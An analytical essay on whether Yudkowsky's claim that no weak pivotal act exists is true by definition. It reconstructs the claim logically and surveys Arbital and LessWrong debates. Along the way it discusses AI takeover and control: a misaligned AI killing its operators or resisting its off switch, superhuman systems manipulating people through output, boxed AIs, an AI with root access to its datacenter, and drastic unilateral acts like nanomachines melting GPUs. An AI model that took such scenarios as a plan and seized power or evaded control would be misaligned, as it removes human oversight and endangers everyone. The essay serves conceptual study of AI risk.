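# Is the claim that no weak pivotal act exists true by definition?

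## What the claim says

In writing on AI safety, a pivotal act is one that decisively improves humanity's prospects, typically by ending the danger that someone builds an AI that destroys the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, holds that no AI weak enough to be safe could make such an act possible. He set out this view in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. The seventh item ends with the sentence "There are no pivotal weak acts."

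Readers disagree about whether the claim is empirical or true by definition. Yudkowsky presents it as a fact about the world. He says people have looked for a weak pivotal act and found none because none exists. Some of his readers answer that his terms rule out any task a safe system could do, so the search could not have succeeded. If they are right, the claim carries no information about AI. Judging between these views requires knowing exactly what he claims, which takes some work because he puts several conditions into one sentence and explains some of his terms only elsewhere in the list.

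### Why a pivotal act at all

Alignment means giving an AI goals that people can survive. Yudkowsky would settle for a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks nobody is on course to achieve even that.

In item 4 Yudkowsky argues that if the first company able to build AGI sees the danger and holds back, others will catch up. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing their methods. He reckons that two years after the leader can destroy the world, five other actors will be able to, followed by groups with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power. If all the strong actors abstain together, they only delay the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely across the whole Earth. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*,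 an item-by-item review of the list, reads the item the same way, saying that a treaty would help a great deal but that somebody in a small country with enough chips could eventually build AGI.

Yudkowsky doesn't explain how he arrived at the two years or the five actors. His argument doesn't depend on these figures, since it requires only that somebody careless builds a dangerous AI before the world has found a way to stop them.

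Yudkowsky therefore argues in item 5 that building a harmless system is not enough. His example is a sponge, which is very safe and easy to get, but owning one does not prevent Facebook AI Research (Meta's laboratory, his stock example of a careless competitor) from destroying the world six months later. He calls this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. When people ask him why nobody restricts AI to some harmless-sounding job, he replies that the job sometimes requires a powerful and dangerous mind, but more often it is harmless enough and would not stop the competitor.

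So whoever has AGI first must use it to do something large enough to remove the danger before others have it too. This is the pivotal act of item 6. In a written debate in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who is more hopeful about alignment, Yudkowsky estimated that the first group would have between three months and two years at best before others caught up.

His usual example is "burn all GPUs", in which an AGI designs self-replicating nanomachines that spread through the open air and melt the world's AI chips. He does not propose doing this. The machines would have to navigate an enormously complicated world, which would make them needlessly hard to align, and he told Ngo that he had an easier act in mind that was equally far outside the bounds of political discussion. He calls the example a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act requires, and he uses it to test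 alignment proposals by asking whether they could align a system able to shut down every GPU on Earth. He says many clever-sounding proposals fail this test.

### The conditions

In item 7, Yudkowsky denies that there is a weak pivotal act, one that needs only a weak AI and would be the obvious way out. Such an act would have to meet three conditions. The AI must be passively safe because it is weak. The act must stop any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. People must be unable to perform the act now without AI, since otherwise they would have no reason to wait.

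The year is a rough figure. Yudkowsky speaks of six months or three years in item 6 and of two years in item 11. His test is whether the other builders could still go ahead. He gives the example of deploying GPT-4, an OpenAI language model not yet released at the time, on Twitter to supply scientifically literate arguments about everything. That might improve public debate, and he grants that it would be "cool", but it fails the test because a competitor or an eager open-source group would still finish its own AGI.

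The general definition of a pivotal act is broader than this. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes a definition from MIRI's circle, which covers actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The people who wrote that definition ask others not to stretch it to new cases, but the post's writer thinks most people picked the term up from context. Item 7 narrows the definition to one task, preventing the other AGI.

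The claim depends heavily on the condition that people cannot do the act now, which is easy to overlook. Yudkowsky argues that they cannot because anyone who tried to stop the other builders would face opponents of roughly equal ability who do not want to be stopped. In the conversation with Ngo, he said more tentatively that if the act did not require superintelligence, people could do it at once, but that no such act exists "so far as I can tell". Whether an act meets the condition can also change over time. If people cannot do an act this year but learn to do it next year, it then stops being a weak pivotal act, whatever its effect on the world.

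For the same reason, someone can accept the claim and still hope that people will save themselves without AI. The leading hope in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* is that worldwide coordination will keep anyone from building powerful AGI for long enough to make people more intelligent or find some other solution.

The wording of the claim has changed slightly. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote "pivotal weak act", which most readers now reverse to "weak pivotal act". In the version of the list that MIRI hosts, last updated in May 2025, item 7 has "pivotal weak use" instead, though items 11 and 30 keep the old phrase. The conditions are the same in both versions. A more important change is that the original explains why nobody "in this community" has named such an act, while the later version drops "in this community" and so describes a search by everyone rather than by one group.

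### What "weak" means

The word "weak" is easy to misread. *Is this a weak pivotal act*, a question on the forum LessWrong, asks whether nanobots that eat only "evil AGIs" would qualify. The writer had taken "weak" to mean politically inoffensive. A reply explained that the act has to be safe because of its weakness, so anything that would end in catastrophe if the AGI were misaligned does not count. The questioner, who had no side in the dispute, accepted this and remarked that a weak pivotal act then sounded very hard, and probably impossible, which is the simplest form of the suspicion that the claim is empty.

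Yudkowsky comes closest to defining passive safety in item 10, which is about training. Nobody can teach an AI to be safe by running a lethal one, watching whether it kills its operators, and correcting it afterwards, so training on an AI that is not yet aligned has to happen at some lower level, where its "currently-unaligned operation does not pose any threat". So a passively safe system is one too weak to cause a catastrophe even if its goals are wrong and nobody restrains it. Item 9 contrasts this with a nuclear core, which stays stable only as long as its designers' safeguards hold. A powerful, perfectly aligned AGI would also be safe, but in the way that a well-run reactor is safe. If it melted every GPU and harmed nobody, it would have performed a pivotal act, but this would not refute the claim that no weak pivotal act exists.

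Item 10 defines the level of danger as "intelligence*capability", or how clever the system is multiplied by how much it can do. Yudkowsky adds that anything substantially smarter than people poses a threat at any realistic level of capability, because merely producing output that people look at is probably enough for it to get its way. In his view, then, confining a superhuman system does not make it weak in the relevant sense, even though the product alone suggests that a brilliant system with no means of acting could be as safe as a stupid one.

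In item 11, Yudkowsky uses "weak" differently, to describe an act that relies on an ability engineers could train to a safe level, in a safe setting where millions of runs cost little, and then use in the world. "There is no pivotal act this weak", he writes. He argues that an AI that performs only in situations close to its training can do only what it has been able to practise. A million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too expensive, and nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, because people will notice.

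In item 7, weakness is a matter of how much harm the system could do. In item 11, it is also a matter of how cheaply the system could learn. An act that met item 11's description would refute item 7 as well, provided that a "safe level of ability" there means passive safety. But if a harmless system learned its one useful skill from a few slow and expensive real-world experiments, and that skill made a pivotal act possible, this would refute item 7 but not item 11. Item 7 is therefore the stronger denial, and "the impossibility claim" refers to it.

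Yudkowsky also words item 11 more like a report, saying that there is "no known case" and "not for want of people looking". In item 7 he says that nothing like that exists. In item 30 he describes another version, a plan that an AGI produces and people check in full before carrying it out, and denies that this exists either. The safety of such a plan would come from the checking and would not depend on the system being harmless if left to itself.

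### The claim in logical form

Let *x* stand for an AI system and *a* for an act. Write Safe(*x*) for "*x* is passively safe", Enables(*x*, *a*) for "*x* makes *a* possible", Pivotal(*a*) for "*a* stops every other AGI from destroying the world", and Human(*a*) for "people can do *a* now without AI". The impossibility claim is then:

¬∃*x* ∃*a* [ Safe(*x*) ∧ Enables(*x*, *a*) ∧ Pivotal(*a*) ∧ ¬Human(*a*) ]

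In words: there is no pair of a system and an act such that the system is passively safe, the system makes the act possible, the act is pivotal, and people cannot do the act without AI. "Makes possible" covers an AI that performs the act itself and equally an AI that hands people a design or a discovery which they then use. By ordinary logic the same claim has a second form:

∀*x* ∀*a* [ ( Enables(*x*, *a*) ∧ Pivotal(*a*) ∧ ¬Human(*a*) ) → ¬Safe(*x*) ]

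On this reading, the claim that no weak pivotal act exists is equivalent to saying that any system that puts a pivotal act within people's reach for the first time would be dangerous if its goals were wrong. The original wording sounds like the result of a search. Restated this way, the claim sounds more like a law connecting two kinds of power, and it is easier to see what someone would have to argue to defend it.

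Each condition rules something out. A sponge is passively safe but enables no pivotal act, while the GPU-burner enables one but is far from safe. If governments could halt all work on AGI next month with telephones and inspectors, that would be a pivotal act, and a spreadsheet might help with it, but people would not have needed AI to do it.

The formula leaves open which systems *x* ranges over. Yudkowsky qualifies his whole list by writing that "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle." He imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that actually work, and thinks people who had it could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He denies that people will find such methods in time, given that the first serious mistake kills everyone. He similarly told Ngo that his model of intelligence rules out "very very little."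 So *x* covers the systems that people could build in practice before somebody else destroys the world.

That counts against reading the claim as a definition, since a definitional truth would hold in principle as well as in practice. But his illustration weakens this evidence. The textbook would let people build a *strong* system that is safe by design. He does not say it would also explain how to build a weak system that could save the world, so a critic can accept the textbook example and still suspect that the meanings of the words rule out a weak pivotal act.

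### True by definition, unfalsifiable, or hard to check

A statement is true by definition when the meanings of its words make it true, whatever the world is like. For example, "The shortest road from the village to the station is no longer than any other road between them" is true of every village, and nobody needs to measure the roads to confirm it. A statement is unfalsifiable when no possible observation would be accepted as showing it false. Suppose a man says that a ghost lives in his attic. When visitors sit up all night and see nothing, he says that it hides from visitors, and he has another answer when cameras and thermometers detect nothing. His claim is unfalsifiable, but the meaning of "ghost" does not guarantee that his attic contains one, and the claim may well be false.

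As worded, the claim that no weak pivotal act exists would be refuted by one passively safe system that makes one pivotal act possible. "No four-leaf clover grows in this field" is a similar claim. Checking it might take a week, but everyone agrees beforehand that finding one such clover would refute it. The claim about pivotal acts would be true by definition if "passively safe" meant, explicitly or on analysis, "unable to make a pivotal act possible", because it would then only deny a contradiction. It would be unfalsifiable if its defenders met every proposed pair of system and act with a new reason for not counting it. Yudkowsky's stated definition of passive safety concerns the harm a system could do, and his definition of a pivotal act concerns the harm the act prevents, but his critics suspect that the power to do such harm and the power to prevent it are the same.

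## The case that the claim is true by definition

Nobody seems to have published this suspicion as a full argument. The essay *unfalsifiable stories of doom* comes closest, accusing Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares of using unfalsifiable theories to hide a lack of evidence. But that complaint is about the pair's whole account of AI, and a theory can be unfalsifiable without being true by definition. Even people who dislike pivotal acts may accept the claim. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that it is safer for many institutions to bring about a good outcome together than for one laboratory to plan it alone, yet it quotes and endorses item 7.

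Anyone who wants to weigh the charge therefore has to assemble it from exchanges on LessWrong and from Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky wrote reference entries on alignment in the years before *AGI Ruin*. Most of the people who wrote this material were not making the charge, and some were defending him. The material supports three versions of the charge. Each adds a premise about what the words mean, and with that premise the impossibility claim follows by logic alone. The dispute is then over whether Yudkowsky ever accepted the premise.

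### "Weak" as the opposite of "advanced"

In the Arbital entry on pivotal acts, an advanced agent is one with "enough cognitive capacity to cause an astronomically significant event, positive or negative". An astronomically significant event is one that makes a large difference, good or bad, a billion years later, and pivotal acts are the good ones. A critic can reason from there:

1. An advanced agent is one with enough cognitive capacity to cause an event that decides humanity's long-run future, for good or ill.
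2. A pivotal act is an event of this kind.
3. So any agent with the capacity to carry out a pivotal act is advanced.
4. "Weak" means "not advanced".
5. So no weak agent has the capacity to carry out a pivotal act.

The last line follows without any knowledge of computers or nanotechnology. The entry's older wording supports the critic's case even more strongly. Until November 2021, "pivotal" covered both saving the world and destroying it, and an advanced agent was one able to "cause a pivotal event, positive or negative". "Advanced" therefore meant "capable of something pivotal", and the first three steps become a single step.

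An example shows how much the definition could exclude. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes an AI that can predict how proteins fold, work backwards to design new ones, and engineer well enough to reach molecular nanotechnology. The entry says such a system has potentially pivotal capabilities "regardless of its other cognitive performance levels". Suppose a program does all this superbly but doesn't know that people exist, or that it runs on a computer somebody could switch off. By step 4 this program isn't weak, whether or not it would hurt anyone. A critic could fairly object that people who used this definition to search for weak pivotal acts would reject their best candidates without examining them.

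The problem is in step 4. Yudkowsky doesn't use the word "advanced" in item 7. He ties weakness to passive safety, which depends on the harm a system could do. Arbital's account of "advanced" is also looser than step 1 suggests. *Advanced agent properties* introduces the word as an informal term, or a placeholder, without a neat set of necessary and sufficient conditions. The word applies to machines powerful enough that special safety methods become relevant to them and that they can be decisive in world events. The entry then lists properties that might make an agent powerful enough for one "and/or" the other. In a comment below the entry, a reader asked whether an agent had to meet both conditions, because they thought either should be enough and expected some systems to meet only one unless the two turned out to be equivalent.

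The derivation depends on the answer. Take a harmless system, one that needs no special safety work, and suppose that it could nevertheless decide the course of events. Whether it is advanced or weak varies with the reading:

| What makes a system "advanced" | The harmless but decisive system is | Does the derivation work? |
|---|---|---|
| It can decide events | advanced | Yes |
| It needs safety work or can decide events | advanced | Yes |
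| It needs safety work and can decide events | weak | No |
| It needs safety work | weak | No |

On the last two readings, the definition allows exactly the kind of system that Yudkowsky says doesn't exist. He adopted the last reading himself in an entry on a related term, *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), which describes an AI capable enough that people must think about it differently from robotic cars and start applying alignment theory to it. His example is an AI that tries to stop people from pressing its off switch. Nobody needs to worry about this until the AI knows that it has an off switch and that pressing it would frustrate its goals. A system could know both things and still be far too limited to change history. If "weak" means "not yet in need of alignment theory", it comes close to "passively safe", and the meaning of the word doesn't settle whether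 a weak system could make a pivotal act possible.

Step 5 also falls short of the impossibility claim because it covers only agents that carry out a pivotal act, while Yudkowsky's denial also covers a system that merely hands people a design or a discovery. Arbital has a separate heading, "advanced nonagent", for powerful programs that do not observe the world, model the consequences of their actions, and act. A critic could stretch "cause" to cover supplying the decisive idea, but this departs further from the definition's wording.

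So the derivation works only if "weak" means "not advanced" and the power to decide events is enough to make a system advanced. The entry on pivotal acts supports the second condition, but nothing in item 7 supports the first.

The closest anyone comes to attributing it to Yudkowsky is a comment under the post that asked people not to stretch the term "pivotal act". The commenter wanted to drop the term, and complained that Yudkowsky and people who think like him keep dividing continuous quantities into two categories. According to the commenter, they start with pivotal acts, then divide AI systems by power into "strong systems", which are capable of pivotal acts, and "weak systems", which are not. They then use the same division for other things, such as interpretability tools (methods for finding out what goes on inside an AI), which on this view help with weak systems and fail with strong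 ones. They end up with many labels and only a few quantities that still vary by degrees. The commenter was glad for somebody to try this approach but expected it to fail.

This is an opponent's description of a habit of thought, and the commenter did not say that the impossibility claim is empty. But it suggests a better accusation than the bare derivation does. Suppose somebody draws the line between weak and strong at the ability to perform a pivotal act. "No weak system can perform a pivotal act" is then true but tells us nothing. If the same person then treats everything below the line as harmless and everything above it as lethal, they are treating a claim about danger as certain when only the claim about labels is. Yudkowsky wants to conclude that whoever saves the world with AI must run a system that could kill everyone. To get there from the definition, somebody would still have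 to show that the systems just above the line are dangerous.

Yudkowsky doesn't make this slip in item 7, where he says that nothing able to perform a pivotal act is "passively safe in virtue of its weakness". He treats safety and weakness as separate ideas and asserts a connection between them. Someone who knows only the slogan "there are no weak pivotal acts" could easily make the slip.

### Nothing between harmless and unnecessary

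The second derivation comes from somebody who agreed with Yudkowsky. In a 2022 question-and-answer thread about AGI safety, a reader quoted item 7 and asked how Yudkowsky could be so confident, since it is generally hard to prove a negative. A commenter offered what they called one part of the reason. They argued that an AI weak enough to be safe without being aligned has little power and can't achieve anything that "a committed group of humans" couldn't achieve without it, so anyone who can name such an act doesn't need the AI.

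In the notation introduced earlier, the commenter's premise is:

∀*x* ∀*a* [ ( Safe(*x*) ∧ Enables(*x*, *a*) ) → Human(*a*) ]

The premise means that if a passively safe system makes an act possible, people can do that act without the system. But a weak pivotal act has to satisfy ¬Human(*a*), because Yudkowsky requires that people be unable to do it now. Given both the premise and this condition, every proposal must fail, either because the AI isn't passively safe or because people could have done the act themselves.

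This argument doesn't use Pivotal(*a*), so if it works, it shows that a harmless AI can never do anything people can't, whether or not the act would save the world. That is hard to believe, because a chess program can beat any committed group of grandmasters and threatens nobody. Someone who kept the premise as a stipulation would have to call the chess program dangerous, and "safe" would then have neither its ordinary meaning nor the meaning Yudkowsky gives it.

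A defender could restrict the premise to acts that matter here, and say that whatever *pivotal* act a passively safe system makes possible, people can do without it:

∀*x* ∀*a* [ ( Safe(*x*) ∧ Enables(*x*, *a*) ∧ Pivotal(*a*) ) → Human(*a*) ]

But this is the impossibility claim reworded, because if nothing meets all four conditions, then whatever meets the first three fails the fourth. The chess program is not a counterexample to the restricted premise only because that premise already contains what the commenter set out to support. A useful premise would have to fall somewhere between the unrestricted version and this one, for example that harmless systems can't help anyone overcome determined opponents of roughly human ability. That would be a reason to believe the claim, and it would clearly be about the world.

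The commenter also writes of what a committed group "couldn't do", with no time limit, while Yudkowsky writes of what people can't do "right now". Suppose a committed group could find a way to stop dangerous AI in ten years, and a harmless program could find it in six months. The commenter's premise would still be true, since people could do it without the program. But the program would have made a weak pivotal act possible, because Yudkowsky estimates that the first group to build AGI has at most two years to act. The derivation therefore works only if "couldn't" means "couldn't in time", and a claim about how much a harmless program can speed up a search is harder to present as true by definition.

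The word "committed" causes a similar difficulty. People can't stop AI today partly because so many of them don't want to. If a harmless system somehow brought them to agree, it is unclear whether they would have done something they could have done without it. A committed group could have done it, but no such group existed. Yudkowsky dismisses a similar proposal, setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to improve public debate, on the grounds that it would not stop the competitor. He doesn't argue that the system would be dangerous, or that people could write the same arguments themselves. If he had thought that every proposal must be either dangerous or unnecessary, he would have had no reason to ask whether this one worked.

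The commenter seems to have meant the premise as a finding rather than a stipulation, since they offered it as a reason for confidence and hedged it with "I think". The difference would matter if someone showed them a harmless program that does something no group of people can do. They would give up or narrow the premise if they meant it as a finding, but would stop calling the program harmless if they meant it as a stipulation. Yudkowsky's reasoning in item 7 is of the same kind as the commenter's. He infers that because people can't overcome opponents as able as themselves, they must resort to a mind that can do what they were not close to working out. He does regard anything substantially smarter than people as a threat. But being able to do one thing that people can't is much less than being substantially smarter than they are, and the derivation would require him to treat the two as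 the same.

The commenter ended by asking, if people knew how to stop future AGI reliably without destroying the world, "in a sense haven't you solved alignment already?" This is true only in a sense, since a worldwide ban on AI chips would not improve any AI's goals. If "solving alignment" covers every way of averting the catastrophe, then it is trivially true that nobody can avert the catastrophe without solving alignment. A reader raised the same worry in November 2021 by asking whether anything besides solving the alignment problem would count as pivotal. One reply said that the term is not limited in this way "by definition", and that nanomachines that melted the world's GPU farms and blocked the building of new ones would count, because they would suspend the development of AGI indefinitely. Those machines would not show anyone how to align a later AI, so the usage is clear on this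 point and the critic is wrong.

### Treating the power to save the world as a danger

The impossibility claim also follows if people call a system unsafe whenever it could make a pivotal act possible. Then, by definition, no passively safe system could make a pivotal act possible. That makes the condition about what people can do without AI redundant.

The LessWrong question about nanobots that eat only "evil AGIs" shows why an outsider might suspect that the claim is true by definition. The questioner had seen the phrase "there are no weak pivotal acts" fairly often without finding an explanation, so they guessed why the proposal would not qualify. Weak might mean passive, and hunting down AIs might be too active. The nanobots might be illegal, though the questioner thought other laboratories would welcome them, since they could then build whatever they liked without worrying about safety.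 Or even an aligned superintelligence might be unable to make nanobots accurate enough to spare innocent machines. The questioner also joked that the proposal might qualify and everyone else might be wrong. Someone who knows only the slogan could take any of these objections for the rule that excludes the proposal.

None of them was. The rule was that safety had to come from the AI's weakness. After someone explained this in a reply, the questioner conceded that a weak pivotal act was "probably impossible".

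The charge succeeds only if the reply means that the nanobots' maker is unsafe because it could save the world. But the reply is about what would happen if the maker had the wrong goals. In that case it would be deadly, because an AI that can design self-replicating hunters can presumably design other self-replicating things. Under a different proposal, an AI with the wrong goals might do nothing terrible. The questioner's "probably" also fits this reading, since a claim that is true by definition wouldn't need it. Another reply objected to the engineering instead of relying on the definition. Its objections were that mutations might slip past the error correction until the nanobots ate other things, that releasing them might break treaties and start wars, and that making something that could compete with living creatures for fuel would be much harder than building AGI.

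A critic can drop the crude stipulation and argue that the connection follows from what the words mean. A pivotal act stops everybody else from building a dangerous AGI, including people who do not want to be stopped. That takes the power to overcome them, and a system that can overcome anyone who resists it is what people mean by a dangerous system if its goals are wrong. On this analysis, pivotal systems are unsafe because of what a pivotal act is. This is the best version of the charge, and Yudkowsky's sympathizers sometimes sound as if they accept it. One of them argued in the 2022 thread that an AI able to disrupt other laboratories' plans should also be able to disrupt its own laboratory's plans, even to the point of having "root access to the datacenter", meaning full control of the machines it runs on, but admitted that this does not lead directly to the end of the world.

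The analysis still depends on facts in two places. One is its assumption that stopping the other builders always means overpowering them. A harmless program might find a cheap and reliable way to detect large AI training runs from a distance, and governments might use that method to enforce a ban they already want but cannot police. The program would overpower nobody. Perhaps no such method exists, or the governments would quarrel, but the scenario is not self-contradictory, and it would have to be if the claim were true by definition.

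The analysis also assumes that an AI powerful enough to perform a pivotal act is powerful enough to commit mass murder. Yudkowsky defends something like this in item 8. He says the best methods for solving the problems people want solved readily carry over to problems they would rather leave unsolved, just as any system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. This is a claim about how machines learn, which may be right or wrong, and he would not have needed to make it if "pivotal" already implied "dangerous".

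Others who write about these risks also keep the two ideas apart. In November 2021 an editor, with Yudkowsky's agreement, narrowed "pivotal act" to good events, explaining that questions about how hard such acts are would have "wildly different answers" if destroying the world also counted. The editor thought destroying the world was drastically easier, and also believed that AGI brings both powers at once. That second belief is about AGI, and separating the terms would have been pointless if they referred to a single power. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* likewise includes, as a numbered step that needs support, the claim that it "looks very difficult to safely perform a pivotal act" with an AGI capable of science and engineering. This step is weaker evidence than it seems, because it concerns making a strong system safe, and the dispute is over whether a weak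 one could be useful.

*Bounded AI might be viable* separates usefulness from danger most explicitly. It describes one threshold at which combinations of capabilities create the risk of catastrophe, another at which they deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence, and a "Goldilocks Zone" that would lie between the two. If such a zone is even conceivable, being useful on a large scale and being dangerous are different properties. The zone might still contain no pivotal act, since a system could cure diseases and make people rich without stopping anyone from building AGI.

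The strongest textual evidence against all three derivations is that Yudkowsky's circle once set the search for something very like a weak pivotal act as an exercise. Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* calls it "an open problem" to propose an AI whose limits make it much safer but still let it do something useful enough to prevent catastrophe. The entry describes a failed attempt in which an AI in a shielded box may only write proofs of mathematical statements it is given. A simple program checks each proof, outputs 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and then discards it, so people learn only which statements are provable. This may well be safe, but it fails because nobody has stated a plan for saving the world with that knowledge. The entry doesn't suggest that finding such a plan would make the boxed AI dangerous.

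The entry then suggests three forms that a solution might take. The AI's task might have a goal that is exceptionally easy to specify, or the task might suit an AI that runs on known algorithms and does not improve itself. Both suggestions assume that somebody has solved other parts of the safety problem, so they describe a system that is easier to align, not one that is harmless without alignment. The third suggestion is nearly a weak pivotal act, down to the requirement that people couldn't have managed it themselves. The AI would have so few options that people could survey them all, yet one of them would be a trustworthy and "otherwise unfindable solution" to some challenge, and meeting that challenge would resolve humanity's larger predicament.

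A critic can reply that the problem may have been open only because its terms were less strict than those of item 7, since "much safer" is a lower standard than "passively safe". This reply is somewhat convincing against the first two suggestions, but not very convincing against an AI whose every option people can inspect. By 2022 Yudkowsky had gone from posing the problem to saying that nothing like a solution exists and that there is no reason why one should. If the wording had ruled out a solution from the start, he would have had no open problem to pose.

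## Whether the definition is protected against counterexamples

Even if the definition allows for a weak pivotal act, people who claim that none exists might reject every example. They could decide, after seeing a proposal, that it wasn't important enough to be pivotal or that its effects wouldn't last long enough. The claim would then be unfalsifiable, though not true by definition. Readers have some grounds to suspect this, because Yudkowsky and his colleagues asked others not to extend the term without their agreement, they have narrowed its meaning once, and Yudkowsky mentions several different time limits when he uses it.

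### Who decides what counts

Arbital recommends a guarded definition when somebody expects pressure to stretch a concept. The people who expect the pressure reserve a term for a narrow class of things. Others may not apply it to a new case that isn't clearly inside the definition unless those people agree, and Arbital calls doing so "an unusually strong discourtesy". In Arbital's example, Alice wants a program on evolutionary biology to pay her to watch people buy food in supermarkets. She argues that shoppers are part of nature, so their choices are natural selection. Bob and his fellow researchers start saying "ecologically natural selection" when they mean birds breeding in the wild, and it would be rude of Alice to argue that the new term also covers supermarkets.

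The worry about "pivotal act" is similar. Suppose a funder who fears that AI will wipe out humanity offers grants for "AI safety". An applicant might prefer to write about truck drivers who lose their jobs to robotic cars, because that paper is sure to get finished. The applicant could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each step may be true, but truckers' jobs are one of many influences on growth, and growth is one of many influences on relations between countries, so the paper would barely change humanity's chances of survival. The Arbital entry on pivotal acts calls this a bait-and-switch, since the applicant raises money by talking about the end of the world and spends it on something else.

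The entry compares AI research to dealing from a deck until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a superintelligence that goes well and a black one is fatal. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal. According to the entry, it would be better to estimate each project's effect in numbers, but probably no one can, so it draws a qualitative line.

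This is a sensible reason to protect a word, and it isn't specific to weak pivotal acts. The entry dates from 2015, seven years before *AGI Ruin*. But a rule meant to exclude papers about truckers could also exclude a real solution, because it lets people who now say that no solution exists decide the unclear cases.

Some readers disliked the rule. One commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objected that nobody can just declare something a discourtesy, because manners depend on wider agreement. The commenter thought the entry's claims about how "AI alignment researchers" talk probably referred to about half a dozen people in MIRI's office. The commenter felt manipulated, stopped reading and decided to go on using the term as other people do. The post's writer answered that people only discuss the term because Yudkowsky thought it important, so it's strange to refuse to find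 out what he means by it. Other readers blamed the name, saying that "pivotal act" sounds like ordinary English and invites exaggeration, while a duller phrase such as "gigayear benefit" would need less protection.

The commenter is right that a few people can't decide what is polite for everyone else. But the rule matters less to the impossibility claim than this dispute suggests, because it covers only the use of the word "pivotal" in unclear cases. In item 7 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also states the condition without that word, when he asks for something that prevents any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. Anyone can judge a proposal by that condition without using the word.

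Readers can also use the written definition to correct people who defend it. A LessWrong writer claimed in a post's title that an AI that performs a pivotal act might not buy a lot of time. A commenter cited the Arbital entry and objected that anything that doesn't buy ample time isn't a pivotal act. Someone else pointed to the entry's example of an AI that builds a device to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers still have to solve alignment and might fail, but the entry counts the act as pivotal because they are no longer in an equal race with everyone else. The first commenter accepted the correction.

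The entry also says that if a reader thought of a clever enough use for the boxed theorem-prover, MIRI would make it a research priority. This promise is easy to make, but people who wanted to rule out every example would have no reason to make it.

### How the meaning has moved

The largest change came on 16 November 2021, when an editor removed catastrophes from the meaning of "pivotal". The older list of pivotal events had included an AI with the wrong goals taking over the universe, as well as good events such as making people much more intelligent. It also had examples of events that were not pivotal, including curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis. According to the list, a cure for cancer would be welcome but wouldn't solve alignment, and the same was true of the proof.

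Removing catastrophes from the definition didn't protect the impossibility claim from any counterexamples. Destroying the world could never have been a weak pivotal act, because a passively safe system can't do it. The old meaning would have supported the critics better, because "No passively safe system can cause a pivotal event" would have been true by definition for every pivotal event that was a catastrophe. The new meaning excludes those cases.

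The same edit also narrowed the definition's wording. Under the old wording, an event could qualify by changing "the future conditions under which a win or loss is determined". The new wording describes events that settle a win or drastically increase its probability, so somebody whose proposal would only change the conditions can no longer cite the old line. However, the entry still includes the uploaded researchers, who qualify because they change "the major determinants of winning", so the older, broader sense remains in the examples.

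The time limits are more confusing. Arbital's definition refers to a difference a billion years later. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky says that a handful of cooperating projects could not stop an outsider's lethal AGI from arriving "3 months or 2 years later". He adds that even a handful of major governments couldn't stop it unless they were willing to start nuclear wars. The limits in *AGI Ruin* range from six months to three years, and item 7 uses one year. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders speak of delaying AGI for as long as necessary.

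Separating how soon an act must work from how long its effects must last clears up part of the confusion. The months and years are guesses about how far the next builder is behind the leader. If the next builder needs six months, an act that takes effect in two years comes too late, but holding the builder back for six months would not necessarily be enough. "As long as necessary" refers to how long the effects must last, and "a difference a billion years later" loosely does too. Yudkowsky doesn't make this distinction in item 7, so a reader could easily take "a year later" to mean that a delay of a little over a year would be enough.

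The tests also give different results. The table applies them to four acts that people have discussed. The first needs no AI, so it couldn't be a weak pivotal act, but it helps show what "pivotal" means.

| Act | Does it stop other builders in the next year? | Does it hold them off for as long as necessary? | Does it make a large difference a billion years on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy every chip factory | Only if existing chips are too few or too slow | No, since people will rebuild | Only if people use the delay well |
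| Upload fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed | Not by itself | Not by itself | Arbital counts it as pivotal |
| Set up a world government that polices dangerous technology | Yes, if it works | Yes, if it lasts | The older Arbital entry called it borderline |
| Release nanomachines that melt GPU farms and block new ones | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people use the time well |

The second and third rows are hard to fit under a single standard. A world government that reliably prevented AGI would do what item 7 requires, while the uploaded researchers would stop nobody from building it until they had worked something out. Yet the researchers ranked above the government on Arbital's list. A defender who chose the standard after seeing the proposal could reject the government as borderline and the researchers as too indirect.

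### Whether a delay is enough

The chip factory example comes from an exchange in November 2021. One commenter wouldn't call a nuclear strike on every factory pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt them, or better algorithms would let the old chips run AGI, and everyone would be in the same position again. Another commenter replied that if AI were going to kill everyone within six months to two years, ten extra years would multiply the time for solving alignment by five to twenty, which would certainly be pivotal.

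The second commenter asked whether anything except solving alignment would ever count. If nothing would, they said, the whole argument came down to considering dangerous ways of solving alignment because nobody can find a safe one. The reply about GPU-melting nanomachines answered the literal question, and contrasted an open-ended suspension of AGI with a "brief spasmodic costly delay". It didn't address the commenter's other observation, that every act on Arbital's list that was both pivotal and good seemed to require an aligned AI. Yudkowsky more or less agrees with that observation, but it concerns the acts people have thought of so far, and the definition doesn't require good pivotal acts to involve an aligned AI.

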